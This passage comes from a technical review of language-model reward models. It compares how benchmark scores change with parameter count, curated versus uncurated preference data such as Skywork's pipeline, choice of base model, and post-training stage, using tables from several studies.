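Scores on individual benchmarks rise less consistently with parameter count than the average does. On JudgeBench, the 4B Qwen3 model scored 69.5, below the 1.7B model's 72.9. JudgeBench has only 350 pairs, so a score near 70 has a standard error of about 2.4 points, and a reversal of this size can easily happen by chance.

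In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained reward models with 1.7B, 4B and 8B parameters to judge computer programs. Each of the 52,574 preference pairs they used matched a program that passed every test with one that failed at least one test. The three models scored 78.8, 82.9 and 84.1 on RM-Bench, which covers chat, mathematics and safety as well as code. Scores rose by 7.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters overall, with a smaller gain from 4B to 8B (4.0 points per tenfold increase) than from 1.7B to 4B (10.8).

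The 8B CodeScaler model started from Skywork's 8B Qwen3 reward model rather than an ordinary chat model, so this is not independent confirmation. Assuming the two smaller versions also started from the matching Skywork models, the extra training on code raised RM-Bench scores by 0.1 points at 1.7B, 1.3 at 4B and 1.5 at 8B over those Liu and colleagues reported. The larger models seem to have learned more from the same new data.

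The evidence for this is thin. When Zhu and colleagues tested the 8B Skywork model, they got 81.5 instead of the published 82.6, a difference nearly as large as the effect. But Nvidia's *AceMath* (2024) found something similar in mathematics, where small reward models gained little from additional training data on hard problems. If that pattern holds more widely, how much better data raises a score depends partly on parameter count, because a small model may be unable to make full use of the data.

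The InternLM2 reward models, an older series from Shanghai AI Laboratory, come in 1.8B, 7B and 20B sizes. On the seven-benchmark average, the smallest scored 58.8 and the largest 67.1, a gain of 7.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. The Skywork Qwen3 series has a similar gain of 7.5 points, but its scores are much higher, and even its 0.6B model outscores the 20B InternLM2 model.

### From 0.6B to 32B

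The longest series comes from *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026), which aimed to make a reward model's score at every token forecast the final score. A scalar reward model normally learns only from its last-token score, so its scores at earlier tokens are close to noise. Nikulkov added two penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss, one for differences between each earlier score and the final score, and one for jumps between the scores of neighboring tokens. For comparison, Nikulkov also trained ordinary scalar models and DPO models on six sizes of Qwen3.

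Nikulkov trained each model for a single pass over 90% of Skywork's 80,000-pair dataset, then measured accuracy on the remaining 10% and on RewardBench 2. The 4B scalar model has no RewardBench 2 result.

| Size | Scalar, held-out pairs | DPO, held-out pairs | Scalar, RewardBench 2 | DPO, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 83.9 | 78.2 | 22.4 | 35.5 |
| 1.7B | 86.5 | 79.8 | 28.7 | 42.1 |
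| 4B | 90.3 | 83.3 | – | 51.0 |
| 8B | 90.3 | 83.0 | 47.4 | 51.7 |
| 14B | 93.2 | 83.4 | 72.2 | 54.1 |
| 32B | 93.5 | 82.6 | 73.4 | 52.0 |

On the held-out pairs, the ordinary scalar models gained 5.7 points per tenfold increase in parameters from 0.6B to 8B and 5.3 from 8B to 32B. Taken at face value, these gains hardly shrink as models get larger. The proportional reduction in errors per tenfold increase even grows, since the error rate fell from 16.1% to 9.7% over the first thirteenfold increase and from 9.7% to 6.5% over the next fourfold one.

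However, almost all of the improvement above 8B happens between 8B and 14B, where the batch size also changes. Nikulkov chose batch sizes to suit the hardware, and the listed settings imply half as many pairs per weight update for the 14B and 32B models as for the smaller ones. With a single pass through the data, the two larger models therefore received about twice as many updates. One unlucky 8B run can't explain the jump, because it also appears in the temporally coherent models and in those from a related method that Nikulkov tested. The difference in batch size remains a possible explanation, since all of these models share it.

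Comparisons between models with the same batch size are safer. From 14B to 32B, accuracy rose by 0.3 points, or 0.8 per tenfold increase in parameters. With roughly 8,000 held-out pairs, the standard error at this level of accuracy is also about 0.3 points, so the two models performed effectively the same.

On RewardBench 2, the 0.6B scalar model did no better than guessing, and the score jumped by almost 25 points between 8B and 14B. Lack of capacity is unlikely to explain the smaller models' low scores, because Skywork's reward models with the same Qwen3 bases scored 61.3 at 0.6B and 78.2 at 8B, and an 8B Llama model that Nikulkov trained with the same settings as the 8B Qwen3 model scored 67.3. The smaller Qwen3 models seem to have learned to separate the pairs in this dataset without learning much that carried over to new prompts. From 8B to 32B, the scores rise at a rate of 43 points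 per tenfold increase in parameters, far more than any other experiment supports.

The DPO models stopped improving at a much smaller size. Their held-out accuracy reached 83.3 at 4B and stayed within a point of that up to 32B, so they trailed the scalar models by 5.7 points at the smallest size and 10.9 at the largest. Their RewardBench 2 scores levelled off in the same way. Nikulkov trained the DPO models with different software and a much lower learning rate, and more tuning might have helped the larger ones. Still, the plateau resembles the flat Qwen1.5 results from 2024. If implicit rewards generally benefit less from size, the many DPO chatbots on the early leaderboards made large models look less useful as reward models than they were.

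Parameter count made a bigger difference to the temporally coherent models, which had learned to score partial answers, when Nikulkov had them compare only the first half of each answer. Their accuracy rose from 63.5% at 0.6B to 88.9% at 32B, compared with a rise from 84.2% to 93.6% on complete answers. The half-answer rise is uneven, with dips at 1.7B and 8B, and it has the same batch-size problem, but it fits the idea that extra capacity is most useful when the judgment is difficult. The ordinary scalar models got between 48% and 60% of the half-answer comparisons right, as one would expect, since they never learned to score partial answers.

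### A 32B model ahead of a 72B one

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports a series of reward models in which the largest does not score highest. Each model reads an answer along with instructions to rate it from 1 to 9. The researchers compute the score by averaging the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each digit, instead of having the model write a rating. A model that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 8 gives a score of 7.5. This produces one number in one pass, as in a scalar reward model. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer.

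The team trained four sizes of Qwen2.5 on 130,000 examples. They also trained a second version with extra labels marking each answer as good, normal, or bad. The scores below are averages over RewardBench, the two halves of PPE, and RMB.

| Version | 7B | 14B | 32B | 72B | Gain per tenfold, 7B to 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs only | 70.4 | 72.6 | 74.2 | 73.1 | 2.7 |
| With quality labels | 70.3 | 72.3 | 73.9 | 73.8 | 3.5 |

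In the first version, the gain per tenfold increase in parameters is 7.3 between 7B and 14B, 4.5 between 14B and 32B, and −3.1 between 32B and 72B. The researchers attribute the 32B model's lead to its base model, which they describe as exceptionally good at judging answers before any reward training.

That may be part of the reason, but the scores on PPE's correctness tests suggest a more specific problem. The 72B model beat the 32B model on general knowledge (73.4 against 71.2), mathematics (75.9 against 73.2) and graduate-level science (58.6 against 57.9). It scored 2.7 points lower on instruction following and 12.1 points lower on programming, where its score of 54.1 was below even the 7B model's 59.0. It more likely learned something unhelpful about programs in this training run, since a 72B model is very unlikely to understand code less well than a 7B model from the same family.

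The quality labels support this reading. With them, the 72B model's programming score recovered to 62.0 and the 32B model's overall lead shrank from 1.1 points to 0.1. Scores in this series flatten somewhere above 32B, but the evidence that a larger model is worse is weak.

### Whether returns shrink above 8B

Gains below and above 8B can only be compared fairly on the same benchmark, because ten points are much easier to gain on some benchmarks than on others. In the following table, the gains below 8B come from Skywork's Qwen3 series. For four benchmarks, the gains above 8B come from the ordinal models, in the version without quality labels. For RewardBench 2, they come from the Llama pair that Malik and colleagues trained.

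| Benchmark | Gain per tenfold, 0.6B to 8B | Gain per tenfold, from 7B or 8B to 70B or 72B |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 7.6 | 1.5 |
| PPE, human votes | 4.7 | 4.0 |
| PPE, correctness | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| RMB | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| RewardBench 2 | 15.0 | 3.5 |

The gain is smaller in the upper range on all five benchmarks. It falls by more than three quarters on RewardBench 2 but only slightly on PPE's human votes. The two columns come from different teams that used different data, so the exact ratios are not reliable, but gains also shrink as models get larger within the Skywork Qwen3, CodeScaler and ordinal series.

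Gains inevitably shrink somewhat as scores approach 100, which probably explains part of the decline in gains on RewardBench. It can't explain the decline on RewardBench 2, where the 8B Llama model was still 27 points short of 100. Going to 70B removed only 12% of that shortfall, while going from 0.6B to 8B in the Skywork series removed 44% of the 0.6B model's shortfall.

Other results above 8B vary. Tulu 2 gained 4.4 points on RewardBench per tenfold increase in parameters, almost three times as much as the ordinal models did. In RM-Bench tests by Zhu and colleagues, AceCodeRM, another family of reward models for code, rose from 72.2 at 7B to 76.1 at 32B, or 5.9 points per tenfold increase, although the two sizes may have been trained on partly different data. Nikulkov's 14B and 32B scalar models differed by 1.2 points on RewardBench 2, or 3.3 per tenfold increase. For scalar reward models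 above 8B, three or four points per tenfold increase is a reasonable central estimate, though it may be somewhat low because large models get less tuning.

A gain that small would be hard to see on a leaderboard. If size is unrelated to everything else that affects scores, the expected size correlation is

$$r = g \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of } \log_{10} N}{\text{standard deviation of scores}}.$$

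For the 24 earlier models that Liu and colleagues tested, the standard deviation is 0.39 for the base-10 logarithm of parameter count and 3.1 points for the score. A true gain of 3.5 points per tenfold increase in parameters would produce a correlation of about 0.44. If differences in training data doubled the spread of scores to 6.2 points, the same gain would produce a correlation of only 0.22, even though every developer could still improve its reward model by choosing a larger base model.

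## Experiments that vary only the preference data

Changing the preference pairs while keeping model size fixed often changes a reward model's score more than a tenfold increase in parameters does. In the cleanest comparison, 80,000 extra pairs raised an 8B model's RewardBench 2 score by 4.7 points, while increasing model size from 8B to 70B raised it by 2.7. Skywork AI has reported much larger gains from its second dataset, but it also built the data, trained the models and ran most of the tests.

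### Small curated sets

By 2024, reward models trained on a small, well-chosen set of preference pairs could already compete with models trained on a very large one. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that the InternLM2 reward models were trained on more than 2.4 million preference samples, and Skywork's first reward models on 80,000 pairs selected from public sources. Skywork's 8B model nevertheless averaged 70.1 on the seven benchmarks, against 67.1 for the 20B InternLM2 model. Skywork's model also had a newer base model, so the difference can't be attributed to the data alone.

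Nvidia's HelpSteer2 was smaller still, with about 10,000 pairs that human annotators rated for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Small sets remain in use. The reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) was trained on 82,000 pairs, about 50,000 of them from HelpSteer2 and its successor HelpSteer3.

For some of the remaining pairs, the Nemotron-Cascade team had the stronger of two language models write the bad answer and the weaker one write the good answer. One way to get a bad answer from a strong model is to give it a slightly off-topic prompt, so that the answer reads well but doesn't address the original question. If the stronger model had written the good answers, the reward model could have picked them by style alone.

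### Two sizes and two datasets

Malik and colleagues trained the Tulu 3 SFT models at 8B and 70B, with and without the Skywork pairs, so their results show the effects of both data and size.

| Base model | Tulu data | Tulu and Skywork data | Gain from data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 SFT 8B | 63.5 | 68.2 | 4.7 |
| Tulu 3 SFT 70B | 66.2 | 72.2 | 6.0 |
| **Gain from size** | 2.7 | 4.0 | |

The 70B model beat the 8B model whenever both were trained on the same data, but the 8B model with the better data beat the 70B model with the Tulu data by two points. A leaderboard that listed only those last two models would hide the benefit of size.

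The data gain was 1.3 points larger at 70B than at 8B. CodeScaler and AceMath also hint that larger models gain more from good data, but the 1.3-point difference is weak evidence for this because two runs with the same settings can differ by a point.

An 8B model trained on only the 80,000 Skywork pairs scored 66.7, which is 3.2 points more than the model trained on 270,000 Tulu pairs, so the number of pairs alone doesn't explain the improvement. The Skywork pairs gave the higher score with all five 7B and 8B base models the team tested.

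| Base model | Tulu data | Skywork data | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 63.5 | 66.7 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 62.0 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 62.5 | 65.2 | 68.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4 | 70.5 | 72.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 63.7 | 64.5 | 73.3 |

Adding the Skywork pairs to the Tulu pairs raised scores by 3.4 to 9.6 points. The 9.6-point gain, for Qwen, is the outlier, and nearly half of it comes from the Ties domain, where Qwen's score rose from 62.4 to 87.6.

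Preference data and model size also improved different abilities. For the 8B Tulu SFT model, the Skywork pairs raised Focus from 71.3 to 88.9 and Safety from 81.1 to 89.8, but lowered Math by 4.4 points and Factuality by one. Moving to a 70B model with both collections raised Factuality from 73.3 to 80.8 and Ties from 60.6 to 83.1, but lowered Focus from 88.9 to 77.8.

This makes sense if preference pairs mainly teach a reward model which qualities to reward, and the base model supplies the knowledge needed to detect them. Developers can easily generate pairs with off-topic answers like those in Focus, as *Nemotron-Cascade* did, but 80,000 pairs can't teach a model many new facts.

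Malik and colleagues also trained some 8B models on Tulu pairs with reversed labels. One of them scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2, far below the 25% expected from guessing. A model trained from the same base at the same learning rate, also for a single pass but on normally labeled data, scored 60.0. Bad labels can therefore cancel out the benefits of the base model, and a 70B model would presumably have learned the reversed preferences even more thoroughly.

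### How Skywork curated 26 million pairs

For Skywork AI's second series of reward models, Liu and colleagues began by gathering 40 million public preference pairs from more than 40 sources on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Over 99% of the data contained prompts or answers written by language models. The team then had to work out which labels to trust without reading every pair.

The first stage covered about a million preference pairs. Language models began by annotating each pair with its task type, how objective and how controversial the choice was, the qualities the user probably wanted, and a guideline for judging that pair.

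Human annotators then used these notes to check pairs, starting with Skywork's older 80,000-pair set. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and have a language model run any code. They could also consult chatbots such as GPT-4o and Claude, but had to make the final decision themselves. The pairs they verified formed the gold set, and the pairs that language models labeled formed the silver set.

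Fewer than 20 annotators did this work over about nine months, at an estimated cost of 10 to 70 cents per pair. They completed 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week. That works out to roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total, less than 0.5% of the final dataset.

The first stage ran for eight rounds, each with three steps:

1. **Find the weak spots.** The team trained a Bradley-Terry reward model on the silver set and tested it on the gold set.
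2. **Retrieve similar pairs.** For each gold pair, software searched the unverified pool for pairs with similar conversations and notes. It retrieved more of them when the reward model had done badly.
3. **Label the retrieved pairs.** Several language models judged each one after seeing up to eight similar gold pairs with their human labels. Each model judged the pair more than once, and the team combined the verdicts, first within each model and then across models.

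The number of pairs to retrieve, $k$, depends on the probability $p$ that the reward model gives to the answer the human annotators preferred:

$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5, \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5. \end{cases}$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.7, $8 \times 0.3 = 2.4$, so the search retrieves three similar pairs. If the model scores the wrong answer higher, the search retrieves all eight. Most of the labeling effort therefore goes to the kinds of question the current model gets wrong.

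Showing human-labeled examples to the language models made their labels much better. Without human guidance, the models agreed with the gold labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With human curation and retrieved examples, they agreed on 93% and 84%. People working without language-model tools agreed on 81% and 76%.

The second stage processed the remaining pairs, about 39 million, without human labeling. It used the best reward model from the first stage and a second one, the gold reward model, trained only on human-verified pairs. A pair stayed in the dataset if its original label matched the preference of the gold reward model and that of either the best model or the language-model judges. The judges were needed only when the best model's preference did not match the label.

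This left 26 million pairs. When people checked a random sample, they agreed with 86% of the labels the filter had kept and 92% of its reversals. When two of Skywork's older reward models were used together as the filter, people agreed with only 71% and 60%, respectively.

### What each part of the pipeline added

Liu and colleagues tested the pipeline's parts on an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs. They trained a new reward model after each of the eight rounds, using four treatments of the same accumulated pairs. The scores are averages over their benchmarks.

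| Treatment of the pairs | Seed data | After round 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Original labels, no curation | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtering by language models and a reward model, no human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtering with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtering with human guidance, plus rejected pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

Uncurated pairs brought little improvement in these rounds, and adding 12 million more in the second stage left the model no better than the seed model. Human guidance made a large difference. Reversing the rejected labels added 4.0 points with guidance but only 0.3 without it, because reversal helps only when the filter correctly identifies which labels are wrong.

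The final models show the same effect on a larger scale. The experimental 8B version, also trained on reversed pairs, averaged 88.6 on the seven benchmarks, 2.8 points above the standard 8B model. Liu and colleagues didn't check the reversed pairs thoroughly and warn that some may still be noisy.

In a separate test of the first round alone, curation by language models added 0.1 points to the seed model's score, which could easily be chance, while human curation added 2.3. Giving the language models retrieved gold examples added 0.9 points compared with their unaided labels.

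Those judges were mostly models from 2024 and 2025, and the team couldn't afford to run the strongest reasoning models over the whole pool. Today's models might need much less human guidance.

"Human curation" is also a slightly misleading name for what worked. In another experiment, the same annotators labeled three comparable sets of pairs under different conditions.

| What the annotators had | Average score | Gain over seed model |
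|---|---|---|
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also the notes written by language models | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, chatbots and the full protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

Reward models trained on the three sets had already differed by up to 0.6 points before this test, so the 0.4-point gain from unaided annotators is indistinguishable from zero. The benefit came from annotators who had time, instructions and powerful tools, including language models far larger than the reward model they helped train.

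### Why more uncurated pairs did not help

Random labeling errors alone shouldn't make 12 million pairs worthless. Suppose that for pairs with a clearly better answer, a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random. The Bradley-Terry loss is then lowest when the model gives the better answer a probability of $1-\varepsilon$, which corresponds to a score gap of

$$d = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

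With 14% of labels wrong, the gap between the better and worse answers' scores is about 1.8. With 30% wrong, it shrinks to about 0.85, but the better answer still scores higher, and most benchmarks check only that. More data should eventually average out errors of this kind.

Adding more data doesn't average out systematic errors. If annotators or language models tend to choose the longer answer, for example, each new batch of pairs reinforces the same mistake. Liu and colleagues saw something like this in early experiments, where mixing pairs with contradictory preferences led reward models to rely on superficial features such as text format. Many of the extra pairs may also have been redundant or too easy to teach the model anything, but the gain from reversing labels suggests that wrong labels were a large part of the problem.

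The WildReward experiments show that a small number of systematic label errors can affect a reward model's performance. The labels came from the reactions of chatbot users, who often complain when a chatbot correctly refuses a dangerous request. Peng and colleagues used a language model to find these unjustified complaints and corrected about 572 of the 186,000 labels, or 0.3%. They then used RM-Bench's normal comparisons to test 4B reward models trained with and without the corrections.

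| Test | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 80.0 | 79.3 |
| Math | 74.6 | 75.6 |
| Code | 64.8 | 65.8 |
| Dangerous prompts, where refusing is correct | 28.5 | 90.4 |
| Harmless prompts, where helping is correct | 97.0 | 72.0 |

Accuracy rose by 62 points on dangerous prompts and fell by 25 on harmless ones, so part of the change was a general shift toward preferring refusals rather than better detection of danger. The average of the two safety tests still rose from about 63 to 81, a far bigger change than anyone has obtained on a safety test by moving from 8B to 70B parameters.

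Peng and colleagues also found that, with the same number of examples, models did better when the conversations came from ten times as many users, a kind of variety that filtering out bad labels can't add.

### Other public datasets

Liu and colleagues also trained one reward model on each of 39 public preference datasets, using their own training method, and another on all 39 combined. The differences between the models were large.

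| Preference data | Seven-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B preference mix (best single dataset) | 69.4 |
| All datasets combined | 68.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B preference mix | 68.7 |
| HelpSteer3 | 68.2 |
| Median of the 39 datasets | 65.7 |
| HelpSteer2 | 63.6 |
| HH-RLHF harmlessness data (worst) | 44.8 |

The best and worst datasets are almost 25 points apart, but the nine best are within a point of one another. Most of these nine are broad mixtures, while many of the weakest cover a single skill such as code or harmlessness. Choosing among good general mixtures therefore mattered much less than avoiding narrow or badly labeled data.

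People carefully labeled HelpSteer2's 10,000 pairs, but the dataset still finished below the median, which suggests that data quality is not the only thing that matters. Nvidia's 70B Nemotron reward model, trained on later human preferences for the same prompts and answers, averaged 71.6. The two models also differ in training method, but performance may depend more on the base model when the dataset is small.

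The ranking of datasets also depends on the benchmark. A set of 100,000 votes from the chatbot-comparison site Chatbot Arena produced the highest score on PPE's human votes (69.4), which come from the same site, but its overall average was only 61.7. A developer can raise a benchmark score by training on data that resembles the benchmark, without making a better reward model in general.

### The same base model in different hands

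Several teams have trained reward models from base models that Skywork also used. Comparing RewardBench 2 scores among models with the same base holds size fixed, but these models differ in training method as well as data.

| Base model | Other team's data | Score with other data | Score with Skywork-V2 data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | Nikulkov, 72,000 pairs | 22.4 | 61.3 | 38.9 |
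| Qwen3 8B | Nikulkov, 72,000 pairs | 47.4 | 78.2 | 30.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Malik and colleagues, 350,000 pairs | 72.8 | 84.1 | 11.3 |
| Gemma 2 2B | GRM, a reward model from another team | 59.7 | 66.6 | 6.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Malik and colleagues, 350,000 pairs | 73.3 | 67.2 | −6.1 |

Both datasets behind the 39-point gap for Qwen3 0.6B were curated, so the gap doesn't show how curated data compares with uncurated data. Nikulkov's 72,000 pairs were 90% of Skywork's first dataset, which later served as the seed for its second. The second dataset was also about 360 times as large as Nikulkov's.

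The training methods also differed. Nikulkov used a learning rate of 0.00001 and limited answers to 1,024 tokens, while Liu and colleagues used 0.000003 and allowed 16,000 tokens in total. Training method mattered for this base model. Nikulkov's DPO version, trained on the same pairs, scored 35.5, which was 13 points above the ordinary scalar model.

Llama 3.1 8B was much less sensitive to the training setup. It scored 67.3 with Nikulkov's settings and 71.8 when Skywork trained it on the same collection. Most of the Qwen3 gap could therefore come from a setup that suited Qwen3 poorly.

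For Qwen2.5 7B, the larger and more heavily curated dataset gave the lower score. The Ties domain may explain the difference. Malik and colleagues' Qwen model scored 87.6 on it, while Skywork's Qwen3 models, the most similar ones with published domain scores, ranged from 34.0 to 72.9. The Malik model was also the best of several runs on this benchmark.

Even so, Skywork's data evidently doesn't help every base model equally. The model that leads RewardBench 2 combines that data with Llama 3.1 8B, the base model that has benefited unusually strongly from it.

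### Whether curation explains the leaderboard

Curating preference data can help a small reward model outscore an older, larger one. In a preliminary training run, an 8B model outscored INF-ORM, the best earlier open 70B model, after training on about 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8% of the 16 million then available. The comparison used six benchmarks but not RewardBench 2, which didn't exist yet.

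But 290,000 curated pairs only brought the 8B model level with a 70B model, at an average of about 73.5 on six benchmarks. Most of its eventual lead required far more data. Human-guided filtering raised the average to 79.0 with up to about a million pairs, and the final 8B model reached 86 with 26 million.

Adding millions of preference pairs raised scores a great deal when the pairs were curated, but barely at all when they were not. No experiment has trained the same model on 26 million curated pairs and on 26 million uncurated ones, so the exact number of points due to curation is unknown.

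The evidence also comes mainly from the company that made the data. Malik and colleagues list the same RewardBench 2 score for the released 8B model, so outsiders can confirm the result, but the explanation for it is harder to confirm because repeating the pipeline would take months of annotation. Liu and colleagues did not repeat the whole pipeline with parts removed either, because each round depends on the one before. Another possible problem is overlap between the training pairs and the benchmarks.

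On a private test, the 8B model agreed with human labels 81.2% of the time, compared with 74.3% for GPT-4o and 71.0% for the 1.7B model. This suggests that the gains extend beyond the public benchmarks. However, Skywork also ran this test, and its idea of a good answer may have shaped both the training and test labels.

Large models also influence the results by helping to label the data. The language models that judged Skywork's pairs included Claude, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.1 and the 235B version of Qwen3. When Liu and colleagues combined all their judges into one panel, it averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, nearly the same as the 8B reward model's 85.8.

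The panel scored higher on the two tests of objective correctness, with 89.6 against 83.4 on PPE and 87.8 against 80.0 on JudgeBench, while the 8B model scored higher on the other five. A small reward model can apparently reproduce many of the judgments of a group of large models and careful annotators, but the large models keep an advantage on hard questions with definite answers. The 8B model takes little compute to run partly because larger models did compute-intensive work beforehand.

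The most informative experiment would be to train a 70B reward model on Liu and colleagues' curated data, but nobody appears to have published one. Liu and colleagues trained no model larger than 9B on it. Alibaba's WorldPM-72B may be the closest attempt to combine a large model with a large dataset. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* reports that it was trained on 15 million pairs from public forums and then on another 100,000. Those pairs did not go through Skywork's pipeline.

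The existing seven-benchmark averages fill three cells of another two-by-two table. INF-ORM goes in the lower-left cell because it used training data related to Skywork's first collection.

| Size | First Skywork data or related data | Skywork-V2 data |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 70.1 | 85.8 |
| 70B | 73.8 | No published model |

With the older data, a larger model scored 3.7 points higher, less than a quarter of what the newer data added at 8B. If size added as much with the newer data, a 70B model would average about 89.5. The gain could be smaller because some scores are already close to 100, or larger if big models make better use of good data. The 8B model's first place shows that better data can outweigh a larger base model, but a larger model trained on the same data might still score higher.

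## Differences between reward models of the same size

Reward models with the same parameter count and preference data can still score more than ten points apart. Most of this spread comes from differences in the base model and training settings. Both vary between leaderboard entries, so they can obscure the effect of size even when the preference data is the same.

### Forty base models on the same data

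In December 2024, more than half of the top 30 entries on RewardBench used a version of Llama 3 as their base model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether Llama 3 was a good default. They trained reward models from 40 chat models with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, using Nvidia's HelpSteer2 answers, and scored them on RewardBench.

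They trained each base model in two ways. The first used the usual Bradley-Terry loss on preference pairs. The second used regression to predict the five ratings that annotators had given each answer for qualities such as correctness and verbosity, and scored answers by a weighted sum of the predicted ratings. They searched for the best learning rate separately for each base model and method, so that no model was trained with a rate chosen for another.

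To hold size roughly constant, the team sorted the models into three bands and compared each one with the Llama model in its band.

| Size band | Base models | Method | Lowest score | Llama default | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3B | 12 | Bradley-Terry | 54.8 | 55.6 | 69.9 (Gemma 2 2B) |
| Under 3B | 12 | Regression | 53.9 | 67.8 | 78.6 (Qwen2.5 1.5B) |
| 3B to 6B | 7 | Bradley-Terry | 56.8 | 56.9 | 70.5 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
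| 3B to 6B | 7 | Regression | 74.4 | 77.7 | 80.8 (Qwen2.5 3B) |
| 6B and above | 21 | Bradley-Terry | 54.5 | 68.7 | 76.1 (Qwen2.5 7B) |
| 6B and above | 21 | Regression | 72.2 | 83.2 | 88.1 (Gemma 2 9B) |

The best alternative beat the Llama default by 3 to 14 points. (Ahrabian and colleagues write "3% to 14%", but their full scores show that these are points.) Models in the same size band can differ considerably in size, so part of the largest gain may come from Gemma 2 2B having 2.6 billion parameters while Llama 3.2 1B has 1.2 billion. But Qwen2.5 1.5B, which is only a quarter larger than the Llama model, beat it by about 11 points with both methods.

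Sixteen of the base models have between 7.2 and 8.6 billion parameters, but their scores ranged from 72.4 to 86.5 with regression and from 54.5 to 76.1 with Bradley-Terry training. By comparison, the series of larger models covered earlier gained between 1.5 and 4.4 points on RewardBench from a tenfold increase in size.

The best base model also depended on the training method. Falcon3 10B came third of the 40 with regression, at 85.9, but scored only 57.7 with Bradley-Terry training, the same as a Qwen1.5 model with 0.6 billion parameters. Regression gave the higher score for 37 of the 40 models, and its average across all 40 was 13 points higher. Ahrabian and colleagues saw much more overfitting and instability with the Bradley-Terry loss, unsurprisingly with only about 10,000 pairs, so some of the low Bradley-Terry scores probably reflect failed training more than poor base models.

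The instability greatly weakened the correlation between size and score. Calculated from the full scores, the correlation between the logarithm of parameter count and RewardBench score is 0.79 for the regression models and 0.28 for the Bradley-Terry models, although both used the same base models, answers and benchmark. Erratic training alone can thus make size look much less important than it is. Most of these models are also in the range where size matters most, so the correlation would probably be lower among larger models even with careful training.

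### What predicted a good base model

The experiments to find the best base model by training 40 reward models took about 4,500 GPU hours, so Ahrabian and colleagues looked for a faster method. They compared the reward models' scores with the base models' results on more than 30 standard tests. Results on several tests had correlations of 0.8 or higher with the reward models' scores. The best single predictor was ANLI, which tests whether a model can tell if a statement follows from a passage, using examples written to fool language models.

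A high correlation wasn't enough to pick out the best base models, though, because the top five or ten on any one test overlapped only partly with the top five or ten reward models. The team then fitted a formula that could combine all the tests with training facts such as parameter count. The final formula used only five inputs: two coding tests, a test of recognizing toxic language, a test of following instructions, and parameter count. It improved the overlap by an average of 18% over the best single test.

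Parameter count still helped predict a reward model's score after the formula accounted for the four test results. The improvement in overlap is less certain because the team appears to have measured it on the same 40 models it used to fit the formula.

The researchers also estimated the makeup of each base model's pretraining data by measuring how much probability the model assigned to a million documents from sources such as GitHub, Wikipedia and books. Adding these estimates reduced the formula's average error from 3.2 to 1.7 percentage points. This suggests that pretraining data matters too, but a formula with about ten inputs can fit 40 models well partly by chance.

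### How post-training carries over

Companies first pretrain a language model on a large body of text, then post-train it to follow instructions and behave well. Malik and colleagues tested how much post-training matters by training reward models from different stages of the same model, all on the combined Tulu and Skywork pairs. Ahrabian and colleagues ran a similar test with regression on HelpSteer2.

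| Base model | RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues | RewardBench, Ahrabian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, pretraining only | 64.9 | 72.9 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | 68.2 | 84.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B DPO | 68.7 | 81.6 |
| Tulu 3 8B RL | 68.7 | 80.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.8 | 83.2 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, pretraining only | 68.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 73.3 | 86.5 |

The first five models all come from the same pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, so they have the same size and pretraining. Meta's post-training added 7.9 points on RewardBench 2 and 10.3 on RewardBench. Nearly half of the RewardBench 2 gain came from the Ties domain, where the score rose from 54.1 to 76.4. The Math score hardly changed, going from 61.2 to 61.7.

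The two teams disagree about the later training stages. Ahrabian and colleagues found that reward models built on Tulu's DPO and RL versions scored 2.6 and 4.0 points lower than one built on the SFT version, and they suggest that preference training slightly damages other abilities. Malik and colleagues found no drop with the combined data, and drops of only 0.7 to 1.5 points with either dataset alone. They had done most of their tuning on the SFT version, which could explain drops that small. Supervised training on example answers clearly helps, but the evidence that later stages hurt comes mostly from one small dataset and one family of models.

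Malik and colleagues conclude that abilities gained in post-training carry over to the reward model. Tulu's later versions, for example, are less safe than the SFT version, and the reward models built on them scored about 86 on Safety, compared with 89.8 for the one built on the SFT version. Qwen's strength in mathematics also carried over. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct scored 71.6 on Math, ahead of the 70B Llama reward model's 69.9, a lead of only three of the 183 prompts.

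### Why Llama beat Qwen on Skywork's data

In the Skywork-V2 series, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B scores 6.5 points higher than the one built on Qwen3 8B. Liu and colleagues at Skywork also trained other base models on the same data.

| Base model | Seven-benchmark average |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 79.3 |
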